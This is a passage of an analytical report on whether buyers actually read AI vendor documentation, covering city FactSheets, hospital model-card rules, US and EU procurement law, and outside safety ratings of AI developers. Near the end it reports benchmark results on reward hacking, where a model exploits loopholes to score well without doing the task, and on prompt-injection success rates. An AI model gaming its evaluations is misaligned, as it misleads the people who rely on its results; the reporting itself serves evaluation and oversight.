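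People on both sides also saw the form as a way to build trust. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it felt safe with the city and knew the question wasn't a trap.

One answer can't easily do all three jobs. Suppose a vendor's chatbot gets one question in five wrong. An official judging quality needs that error rate, and the vendor might well share it privately with an official it trusts. But the registry is also a marketplace, so if the vendor publishes the rate there, every competitor can quote it to every city while publishing nothing comparable about its own product. The vendor would do better commercially to write "high accuracy". The vendor in the table that disclosed precision of 79.5% against a target of 90% was more forthcoming than most, and a hurried reader could easily have preferred a rival because of that disclosure.

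### Why vendors held back

Vendors told the researchers they feared that competitors would copy their prompts, their internal rules of thumb and the way they had adapted a model, all of which they regarded as assets. One vendor would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Another complained that "everything's FOIAed", as freedom of information laws let the public obtain much of what a company writes to governments in the United States. This worried small firms most because they seldom have lawyers to advise them on what to release.

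Many vendors also lacked the information. They had built their product on a larger developer's model, such as GPT-4, and didn't know what that developer had trained it on. Several people suggested adding a standard list of common models to the form, so that a vendor could select the one it used.

These explanations account for the poor answers on training data better than they account for the missing test results. A competitor can't reconstruct a product from its error rate. A vendor that builds a permit chatbot on GPT-4 may know nothing about OpenAI's training data, but it can still count how many permit questions its own chatbot gets wrong. Some vendors pointed out that performance depends on each customer's data and setup. That is true, but a result from one customer would be better than none. Some of the 21 forms may lack results because the vendor had done little testing, or because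 the results were poor. Kuehnert and colleagues avoid inferring vendors' motives from the forms, and the interviews can't show whether this happened, because few vendors would volunteer either reason to a researcher.

### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues think the FactSheet works poorly as a test of quality but can work well as the start of a conversation, because officials can follow up on even a vague answer. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through a mandatory human review. An official could then ask who does the review, how often, and what happens when the reviewer disagrees with the system. Another vendor wrote that the conditions in which its product performs badly "totally depend on the use case". The city could respond by describing its own use case.

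The researchers therefore recommend that governments plan for follow-up questions when they use the form, and that they rely on independent audits, pilots or their own tests for rigorous technical evaluation. They say the coalition should not base a quality certification on the forms alone, and could help governments tell each other how products they bought have performed. They also warn policymakers that compulsory disclosure may run into similar problems if companies can answer open questions however they like.

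The favourable reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes mainly from interviews with people who had already chosen to take part in the coalition, and the researchers volunteered there and worked with its leaders. They had no purchases made without a FactSheet to compare against. The form is probably most useful to officials who would not have thought to ask about human review but can tell when an answer is vague. Officials who already know to ask could do so without the form, and others may accept a vague answer even with it.

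The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends that states make vendor fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing a contract. It is based on an analysis of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, in which 77% of provisions were boilerplate and only 5.3% addressed transparency. Requiring fact sheets would probably get them from vendors that now refuse to fill them in, but a vendor could still write "high accuracy" unless the state also specified what counts as an adequate answer.

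### What city staff could do with the answers

In an earlier study, *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024, when the FactSheet was new. Most of the cities did not plan to adopt the coalition's templates whole, and picked the items that mattered most to them. Three of the researchers later worked on the FactSheet study, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

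Staff often didn't know what to do with the replies. A privacy manager in a large city described asking vendors for their R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome a model accounts for. "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" she said. She wanted someone to set acceptable levels of accuracy and error, but the existing guidance left that to each city. In terms of the five steps of use, her department had requested and opened the information but could not understand it well enough to act. In other cities, nobody knew what to request. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it might give residents false information.

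Many vendors refused to complete FactSheets or answer questions in tenders, citing intellectual property. Some would not tell a city how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups, or whether they would train their models on the city's data.

A city official whom the researchers call Rebecca turned down a product when the vendor told her that basic performance information was "proprietary". Her city's policy made that answer unacceptable, and no department could buy AI without a review. Elsewhere, the staff who reviewed AI couldn't stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards. One city that was buying autonomous drones wrote its rules of use to keep them out of conditions where the vendor had disclosed that its technology was inaccurate. These are two of the clearest cases on record of a buyer acting on what a vendor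 did or didn't disclose about an AI system, although neither involved a published system card.

Reforming tender documents would also miss most of the AI that cities use. According to Johnson and colleagues, cities usually get AI without a competitive tender. Employees sign up for free services or buy cheap ones with a government purchasing card, vendors donate tools, and a city can adopt a contract that another government negotiated. One generative AI pilot cost a city five dollars. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already has, and staff in several cities struggled to switch them off. In such cases, a city sends out a FactSheet only if it has a separate AI review that covers them, as three of the seven cities did.

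English councils have similar difficulties. *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, draws on interviews with 29 experts and a workshop with 17 participants. It reports that many council procurers couldn't interpret the technical information in suppliers' bids, and that suppliers cited intellectual property when procurers asked how a model worked. Some refusals may have been avoidable, because procurers often didn't know exactly which data to ask for and suppliers refused vague requests entirely.

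### Reviewing system cards in British national security

In 2023, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) looked at who would be able to review a system card. For *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), they interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives.

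Their main example of a system card was OpenAI's for GPT-4, which they described as long and free-form. They thought readers could easily be convinced by the evidence in such a card and struggle to notice what was missing, especially without a technical background. They also criticised cards for not separating claims from evidence. The FactSheet vendor that claimed "high accuracy" based on unspecified internal tests is a good example of this problem.

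Interviewees generally agreed that reviewing a card was too much for one person. The reviewer would have to consider performance, copyright, data protection, liability, discrimination and human rights. One interviewee suggested a board of people from several disciplines to advise a senior official, and another wanted to involve the staff closest to the intended use. But some worried that people with the right expertise were scarce and that boards could not review every system. Officials might also hesitate to approve a system that nobody fully understood.

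GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already made review routine. Its Bailo software keeps model cards in a central repository, and each card must pass a technical review and a policy review. This at least makes specific people responsible for reading the card, and few of the surveyed companies appear to have assigned anyone that job.

Powell and Oswald proposed a system card with fixed sections, ideally filled in by the supplier and customer together. Contracts would require the supplier to share evidence, and agencies would invest in people who could assess it. Developers have since addressed part of the complaint about structure. Anthropic's cards now have an executive summary and fairly stable headings, but they have also grown to hundreds of pages, which makes the shortage of reviewers more serious than it was in 2023.

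### From cities to companies that buy frontier models

Frontier system cards are unlikely to have the same lack of test results. The vendors interviewed about the FactSheet had between one and 200 staff. The study doesn't give sizes for the companies behind the 39 forms, but many were probably small too. A company of ten people may have nobody whose job is evaluation, while a frontier developer has teams for it and publishes their results at length. A company that buys directly from Anthropic has plenty of test results but has trouble finding the few that matter for its own use.

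Many companies, however, buy AI as part of a finished product from vendors much like those that filled in the FactSheet, so the findings apply fairly directly to them. An insurer that buys a claims assistant built on Claude could check the developer's system card for Claude's resistance to prompt injection, but only the vendor could tell it how often the assistant misreads a claim.

Companies have an advantage over cities because they can sign a non-disclosure agreement, and freedom of information laws generally don't cover what a private supplier tells a private customer. A vendor that would write "high accuracy" in a public registry might therefore give a bank the real figure. Frontier system cards are public, so developers also have to think about competitors and journalists when writing them. The cards still sometimes include bad news, such as the low refusal rate for malicious requests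 in Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card.

The shortage of skills is probably the finding that applies best to private buyers. Staff in American cities, English councils and British security agencies all reported it, and people at techUK's workshop said the same of procurement professionals. A software company with its own machine-learning engineers may well be an exception, but a regional bank would probably lack the skills, much as cities do, and have to ask outsiders to interpret the documentation it received. City officials did this in a way when they relied instead on security attestations such as SOC 2.

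The subject matter of these requests is less relevant to frontier safety. Officials asked about bias, accuracy, data and oversight, which affect their residents and legal duties. The published accounts of the two American studies don't mention weapons uplift or loss of control. They therefore provide no evidence of demand for frontier safety work, even among these buyers, who cared enough about documentation to join a coalition for it.

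A large company may have more bargaining power than a city when it buys from a ten-person vendor, but few customers are big enough to make a frontier developer rewrite its documentation. Several city employees told Johnson and colleagues that they were frustrated at having to plead even with their own suppliers for basic information, such as how a vendor would use residents' data. They thought the law should require vendors to provide it as a condition of sale.

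## What happened when rules made AI documentation compulsory

Since January 2025, American hospitals have had roughly the law that those city employees wanted. It requires developers of certified health-record software to supply standard information about the software's predictive tools. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. When the government proposed to drop it, officials said they had no public evidence that anyone at a hospital had ever looked at the information.

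A law on documentation can create three duties. A duty to supply requires the developer to write the document and make it available. A duty to collect requires the buyer to obtain the document before signing a contract. A duty to act requires the buyer to do something because of what the document contains, such as reject a tool that has no test results or record why it is acceptable anyway. A buyer can fulfil the duty to collect by filing the document unread, but someone has to read it to fulfil the duty to act. The American city whose policy made "proprietary" an unacceptable answer had given its staff a duty to act, and an official there turned a product down.

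### Source attributes in hospital software

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic health records. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that certification is voluntary for developers, but that hospitals need certified software for a Medicare programme that affects what they are paid. Developers that want hospitals as customers therefore have little choice but to take part. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

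In January 2024 ONC published the Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability rule (HTI-1). It covers software that helps staff make clinical decisions, including predictive tools such as one that estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Developers had to supply "source attributes" for these tools, meaning facts about how each tool was built and tested. ONC also calls this its "model card" requirement. The table gives the main source attributes for predictive tools, from HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

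| Topic | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|
| The tool | Its output, its intended use and the uses that are out of scope |
| Development | The training and test data, and the process of external validation if there was one |
| Performance | How valid and fair the predictions were in test data; the same for external data, if available; references to evaluations of the tool in use, if available |
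| Maintenance | The schedule for checking that the tool remains valid |

This is close to the model card that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. Staff didn't have to go looking for it because, according to HIMSS, the software had to offer the information in plain language on the screen itself, through a drill-down menu or through a link. But some of the most useful items, such as results on patients outside the developer's own data, were compulsory only "when available".

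A careful reader of such a card might have spotted the flaw in one well-known algorithm. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes the algorithm, which hospitals and insurers across the United States used to pick out patients for extra care. It used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have less access to care and therefore lower costs, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A card that gave the tool's output as "predicted cost" would have contained the clue, but a reader would still have had to realise that a patient can be very ill and cost very little. HTI-1 didn't require any hospital to have such a reader. The certification criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) applies to software, in which the source attributes "must be supported".

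### The government's evidence that nobody read them

On 29 December 2025, in a proposed rule known as HTI-5, ONC proposed to remove the source attributes and end developers' duty to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supply. Part of the reason was that President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and told agencies to review what they had done under it. ONC pointed out in the Federal Register (2025) that it had proposed the source attributes more than six months before that order, but acknowledged that the attributes and the order had aligned aims.

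In the proposal, ONC also reported that developers had told it most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes while caring for patients. ONC added that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed one. It also had no public evidence that the requirement had helped patients, for example by leading a hospital to remove an untested algorithm or test one on local data.

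When ONC adopted HTI-1, it estimated that hospitals with better information would choose more accurate tools, and that for sepsis alone this could save up to $3 billion over ten years. It later wrote in the Federal Register that it understood the benefits were "not being realized". It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would value the information when deciding whether to use a tool.

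The evidence doesn't support so firm a conclusion. The statement about clinical users comes from a letter that the EHR Association, which represents developers of health records, sent on 16 April 2025, less than four months after the first hospitals received the source attributes. The association's members had to produce the attributes at their own expense, and the association complained in the same letter that other technology companies selling similar products didn't have to. Its members may well be right about their users, but they had an obvious interest in saying so.

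The letter also described bedside staff, who are mostly the wrong people to ask. A nurse with a sepsis alert on her screen has to decide what to do about the patient and has little time to study the training data. The hospital decided months or years earlier whether to switch the tool on. Suppose a committee of five read the source attributes at that point, in a hospital with 3,000 clinical staff. Fewer than 0.2% of staff would have opened the information, but it would have informed a decision affecting every patient. ONC said in its own statement that it had no public evidence about administrators either.

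ONC doesn't appear to have had any count of how often people opened source attributes, and its proposal gave no figure. The same proposal did use counts to show that clinicians relied on a function for reconciling lists of medicines. It cited developers' testing reports for 2024, in which customers of Epic, the largest of the three developers it named, had reconciled 66 million medications. Health-record software could probably log each time someone opens a source attribute, so developers may have been able to provide a similar count. They are less likely to do so in future, because the final rule limits their reports of testing results to certain programming interfaces.

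<br>

Published research was also unlikely to exist by then. A study of whether source attributes changed hospitals' choices would have to follow hospitals through a purchase, which can take longer than the year that had passed. Still, a hospital that had dropped a dangerous tool because of its source attributes would have been a strong example for opponents of the proposal, and California's attorney general didn't name one in a nine-page objection.

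### What hospitals and California replied

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on HTI-5 as a whole. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospital and clinician groups objected because, without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI themselves.

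This is some evidence that buyers want the documents, since these groups represent the organisations that would use them. But developers had to produce the documents, so a hospital had little to lose by asking the government to keep the requirement. A hospital might also value the card as protection, because if a tool harmed a patient, it could cite the developer's claims about the tool, even if nobody had read them beforehand.

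Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, answered ONC's arguments one by one in his letter for the California Department of Justice. His office had begun asking hospitals in August 2022 how they dealt with racial and ethnic disparities in the decision tools they bought. Many said they relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally couldn't see how vendors had built the models, and said important information was behind "proprietary walls". Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this made the results fairer.

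Bonta treats these answers as proof that hospitals need model cards. The answers do show that hospitals lacked information, but they are weaker evidence of whether hospitals would read it. The inquiry began more than two years before any hospital received the source attributes, and a hospital that accepts a vendor's claim that a tool is fair might accept the vendor's model card just as readily.

His other evidence comes from the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. In March 2025 the coalition collected just over 150 responses from members, and about 90% rated transparency in AI as important. Members of a coalition devoted to responsible AI were likely to say this, and some respondents work for vendors, academia or professional services firms, not hospitals. The coalition's model cards provide stronger evidence, because 36 health systems,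 including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, accepted them through a voluntary scheme. However, Bonta's letter doesn't describe what their staff did with the cards.

Neither ONC nor Bonta had a count of the people reading source attributes. ONC took this as a sign that the policy had failed, while Bonta relied on hospitals saying they wanted more information. Both may be right, because a hospital can sincerely want information and still not assign anyone to read it. The American cities that asked vendors for performance figures were in a similar position, because they had nobody who could judge the figures.

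Bonta also argued that if providers find the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them instead of dropping them. This is reasonable, since developers could have described what a tool's results mean for a typical ward, or the requirement could have applied at the point of purchase. But a better card wouldn't help much if nobody at the hospital has the job of reading it.

He also told ONC that his own office, which enforces California's consumer laws, valued the transparency. A regulator investigating a biased tool could compare the developer's card with the tool's actual results even if no customer had opened the card, so counting only hospital readers would miss this benefit.

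### The final rule and what hospitals still have to do

ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. The rule removed 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still removed the source attributes and the developers' risk-management duties. National Law Review reports that ONC again relied on developers' statements that most clinical users had not engaged with the information. The EHR Association (2026), whose letter had originally supplied that claim, was still studying the rule but said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

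ONC may address AI oversight again in its next rule, HTI-6, which Legal 500 expects could appear in draft before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the rule would include any new transparency requirement.

Developers remain free to supply source attributes, and hospitals can ask for them in contracts. This will be a better test of demand than the comments were, because a hospital that wants the information will have to use some of its bargaining power to get it, and may have to pay. Commenters on the proposal warned that developers could turn functions they had previously included into paid options. ONC replied that customers probably pay for these functions already, and might now see what each one costs. If a developer does put a price on model cards, sales would show how much hospitals value them, which the compulsory version could not. ONC doesn't expect hospitals to save money in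 the meantime. Legal 500 notes that ONC's analysis assumes developers will spend their savings on new technology rather than cut prices.

Hospitals also have their own duty under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids them to discriminate against patients. Its regulations require them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age, disability and similar factors as inputs. Developers had to include some of this information in source attributes, and the California Department of Justice argued that the law would be much harder to follow without them. From the end of December, developers will no longer have to provide this information, but hospitals will still have to try to find it out. Compliance officers responsible for doing so have a far stronger reason to read a model card than nurses do.

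The hospital case is fairly discouraging evidence about whether companies will read system cards. The documents were short and easy to access, and they dealt with harm to a hospital's own patients, over which it might be sued. Frontier system cards are much longer and deal partly with harm to people who have no relationship with the buyer. However, although nobody demonstrated that hospitals used the documents, some may have.

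### Federal agencies

US federal agencies are buyers that must collect documentation. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for the executive branch, issued two relevant memoranda in 2025. The April memorandum, M-25-22, is a general guide to buying AI that covers matters such as protecting government data, avoiding dependence on one vendor and monitoring a system after purchase.

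M-26-04, from December 2025, is more specific about documents. It applies to large language models and carries out an executive order against what the Trump administration calls "woke AI". When an agency buys such a model, it must obtain at least the following from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card, the last of which describes the data behind a model
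- resources that help staff use the product properly
- a way for staff to report outputs that break the memorandum's principles

An agency can ask for more, such as details of the model's training and evaluations, if it thinks the use calls for it.

Frontier developers already publish cards, so an official can meet the basic requirement by saving a link, much as ServiceNow links to developers' cards in its documentation. The requirement may matter more for smaller vendors that resell a model, since they now have a reason to find out what the developer has published. But a complete file wouldn't show that anyone had reviewed the card. The agency would also need a record of the reviewer's conclusions, which reviews like GCHQ's compulsory ones could provide.

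The memorandum's two principles are that models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. An official who reads the card therefore needs the passages on factual accuracy and political bias, and could skip the frontier safety chapters on biological weapons and loss of control without neglecting anything in the memorandum.

The executive order does contain something like a duty to act, but it concerns how the model behaves. Contracts must let an agency charge the vendor for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the model violates the principles. This gives the vendor good reason to avoid biased outputs. The quality of its system card matters much less, unless an agency uses the card to judge compliance. Agencies can also learn about a model from government testers, and for some purposes may prefer this to the developer's account.

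### The European Union

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to give documentation to any firm that intends to build one of these models into its own AI system. The documentation must give that firm a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable the firm to meet its own obligations under the Act. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

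An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats of inputs and outputs, the licence, the tools needed for integration, and information on the training data. The list is mainly useful to engineers connecting the model to other software. It doesn't mention safety test results, so a firm that wants them has to rely on the more general wording about limitations.

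The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Signatories complete a standard form that marks which items are for firms building on the model and which are for regulators. They also publish a contact address and normally have to answer a firm's request for further information within 14 days. This puts those firms in a better position than the cities whose vendors refused.

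Information about the most severe risks goes mostly to the regulator rather than to customers. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, developers of the most capable models send detailed reports on their tests and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They publish a summary only where it is needed to deal with the risks. A customer that wants to know how much a model could help someone make weapons will therefore probably have to rely on the public system card.

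Many enterprise buyers also have no right to the documentation. A software company that builds a claims assistant on a frontier model is entitled to it, but an insurer that buys the finished assistant is not and has to ask the software company. If the insurer builds its own assistant on the model, it gains that right but also takes on the legal responsibilities of a provider.

The number of firms that ask for more than the standard form should be fairly easy to measure, because each request goes to a known contact and leaves a dated record. The AI Office could ask signatories how many requests they received and what subjects these covered. The answers would show, for example, whether firms ask about resistance to prompt injection or only about file formats. They would not include firms that found everything they needed in the form, and a low total would be hard to interpret without a survey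 of the firms.

Firms that build on these models will have a stronger reason to read the documentation once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a recruitment tool, for instance, will have to identify and reduce the tool's risks. It can't do that properly without knowing the underlying model's limits, so the Act will in effect require it to act on the developer's documentation.

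## Safety grades from outside raters and who uses them

Several organisations score AI developers on safety or transparency, and their results usually fit on a single page. A buyer without the time or skill to read a system card can look up these scores instead. But most of these organisations aim to pressure developers and inform lawmakers, so their scores may not help much in choosing a supplier.

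### How the AI Safety Index works

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine developers. It is the fourth edition since 2024, and the institute still listed it as current in early December 2026.

The institute picks companies mainly by how capable their models are, and includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from system cards, safety policies, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also sends each company a 35-question survey on matters companies seldom disclose, such as how they protect whistleblowers. For the summer edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and the other four did not.

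Seven volunteer experts grade the evidence. Six are academics and one runs an advocacy group, so the panel includes nobody from the companies that buy AI. Reviewers grade only the domains within their expertise, from A+ to F, and each decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and averages the six domains with equal weight. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

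| Domain | Indicators | Example of what reviewers consider | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outside experts can test a model before release | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether the safety policy has measurable thresholds | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether there is a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ | D+ | D |
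| Governance and accountability | 4 | How well the company protects whistleblowers | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models | B+ | B- | B- |

The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also struggles to tell a company that does little about safety from one that does a lot but discloses little. This second limitation matters less than it might seem, since any supplier that won't describe its safety work is a problem for a buyer.

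### Grades in Summer 2026

The table compares the summer results with those in the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025.

| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | -0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
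| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | -0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | -0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | -0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | -0.55 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | New |

Meta was the only one of the eight companies in both editions to improve, rising from sixth place to fourth. xAI and DeepSeek lost roughly half their points. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual abuse images of children on a large scale, and found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

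The smaller changes may mean very little. OpenAI lost its C+ because its score slipped from just above the 2.3 cutoff to just below it, and the text of the summer report still describes its grade as a C+. Between the editions, two reviewers left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. If four reviewers grade a domain and a newcomer who is a full letter stricter replaces one of them, the company's score for that domain would fall by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04, which is more than OpenAI lost.

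A buyer who looks only at a rising grade can also miss that the company has dropped an important commitment. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, although the company had dropped a central commitment from its policy in February. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers also thought Anthropic's policy was the most detailed, and it provides for outside review of the company's risk reports.

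### Other raters

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates developers' frontier safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve published policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs its own decisions. A policy gets a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

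Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the top scorer on every criterion would still get only 51%. The researchers chose a demanding benchmark, so a low score doesn't mean a company is less careful than other technology suppliers.

SaferAI scores companies on what their policies promise, whether or not they keep those promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, the AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that it has since replaced. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

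The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Developers tended to publish test results but gave limited detail about their methods and made limited use of outside evaluators. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, all ranked near the middle. Based on these positions, the researchers suggest that big companies try to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. This may be because customers don't strongly reward openness, but the companies may also fear helping competitors.

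AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also scored developers on their work to prevent catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute says the site was last updated on 15 September 2025, so a buyer who consulted it at the end of 2026 would be relying on scores more than a year old. The institute still uses the site's list of companies' safety research but has to add later publications itself.

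Unlike the ratings above, Credo AI's trust scores are designed for buyers. Credo sells AI governance software, so companies worried about which model to choose are its potential customers. The scores may still be accurate, but buyers should ask how Credo arrived at them, as they would with a developer's own test results.

### Comparing two raters

Five developers appear in both the winter edition of the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's assessment. The two raters worked at about the same time, so they had similar information.

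| Developer | AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (2.67) | 1st (34%) |
| OpenAI | 2nd (2.31) | 2nd (33%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd (2.08) | 4th (20%) |
| xAI | 4th (1.17) | 5th (16%) |
| Meta | 5th (1.10) | 3rd (21%) |

The two raters agree on which developer is better in eight of the ten possible pairs among the five developers. They disagree on how Meta compares with Google DeepMind and with xAI. This agreement is fairly good but less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from both raters ranking Anthropic and OpenAI above the other three.

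The raters differ more on the size of the gaps between companies than on their order. Google DeepMind scores almost twice as high as Meta in the AI Safety Index, but one percentage point lower in SaferAI's ratings. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the written policies, and that Meta's describes in more detail how its models might cause a catastrophe and how it will monitor them after release. Google DeepMind's policy relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other two raters also gave credit for things like safety research, and Google DeepMind publishes a lot of it.

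A company choosing between Google and Meta would therefore find SaferAI's result more relevant if it cares about firm public commitments, and the AI Safety Index more relevant if it cares about a developer's broader record. Few procurement departments will have a view on which matters more, and a department that found only one of the ratings wouldn't know there was a choice to make.

The raters also cover different suppliers. SaferAI scored Microsoft and Amazon, both at 18%, as well as Nvidia and Cohere. None of these four is in the AI Safety Index, although many organisations get their models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud.

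Cohere ranks last in SaferAI's scores, although its policy focuses more than most on customers' ordinary worries. The policy explicitly leaves out the risk of AI acting autonomously or copying itself, on the grounds that research on how likely this is remains immature. SaferAI marks policies down for weakly justified gaps of this kind, which makes its scores awkward to use as buying advice. A bank that wants a model to summarise loan files could reasonably prefer a supplier with Cohere's priorities, whatever it thinks of the rest of the policy.

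### Limits as buying information

The AI Safety Index grades whole companies, so Anthropic's C+ applies to both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, however the buyer configures them. In August, eWeek, many of whose readers work in corporate technology, warned in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the scores "are not certifications" of how safely individual models perform in use.

Tests of individual models show how much a company-wide grade can leave out. Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, has launched a tracker that compares models on 17 benchmarks, and Microsoft's safety leaderboard also scores models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted prompt injection best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Another benchmark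 measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Google DeepMind's C grade therefore covers both a model that is unusually hard to hijack and another that often cheats. A company that wants an agent to read incoming e-mail would learn much more from the prompt injection results than from the grade. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, though it has also developed benchmarks with Nvidia.

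The top grades are also too close together to help the many large companies choosing among the highest-rated developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, and all got a C+ for risk assessment. These differences are large enough to suggest a real ranking, but a modest advantage in price or coding ability could easily outweigh them. Google DeepMind's 1.36-point lead over xAI is much harder to dismiss.

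This suggests that a buyer could use the grades to exclude suppliers, but even a simple rule would give odd results. A company that required at least a B could not buy from any of the nine developers. One that excluded only developers with an F would have ruled out none in December 2025, but three seven months later. One of the three is Mistral, which a European ministry might favour because it wants a European supplier. Mistral had no published safety framework and did not answer the survey, so its low score may partly reflect what it hadn't disclosed.

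The existential safety domain lowers every company's grade but has little effect on the order of the leading companies. Without it, Anthropic's average would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, OpenAI's to between 2.4 and 2.5, and Google DeepMind's to about 2.2. Much of the risk assessment and safety framework domains also concerns severe harm, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, so roughly half the overall grade depends on risks in which an individual buyer has little stake of its own.

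By contrast, user privacy is one of the nine indicators under current harms. If reviewers weighted those nine equally, user privacy would account for 1/54 of the overall grade, or less than 2%. The universities in the EDUCAUSE poll would learn almost nothing from the index about data security, one of the factors they reviewed most often. The Future of Life Institute says companies disclose too little for it to assess how much they spend on protecting their own models from theft.

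Buyers also want to know whether a product will stay on the market, which none of the 37 indicators covers. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. The order affected Anthropic's customers even though the company had the highest grade.

The grades also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence for the summer edition on 3 June, before Anthropic released Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2. A buyer considering either model at the end of the year would find a grade based only on what Anthropic had done and published by that June date. This matters more for safety benchmark scores, which can change with each new model, than for governance, which changes slowly.

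### Whom the raters want to influence

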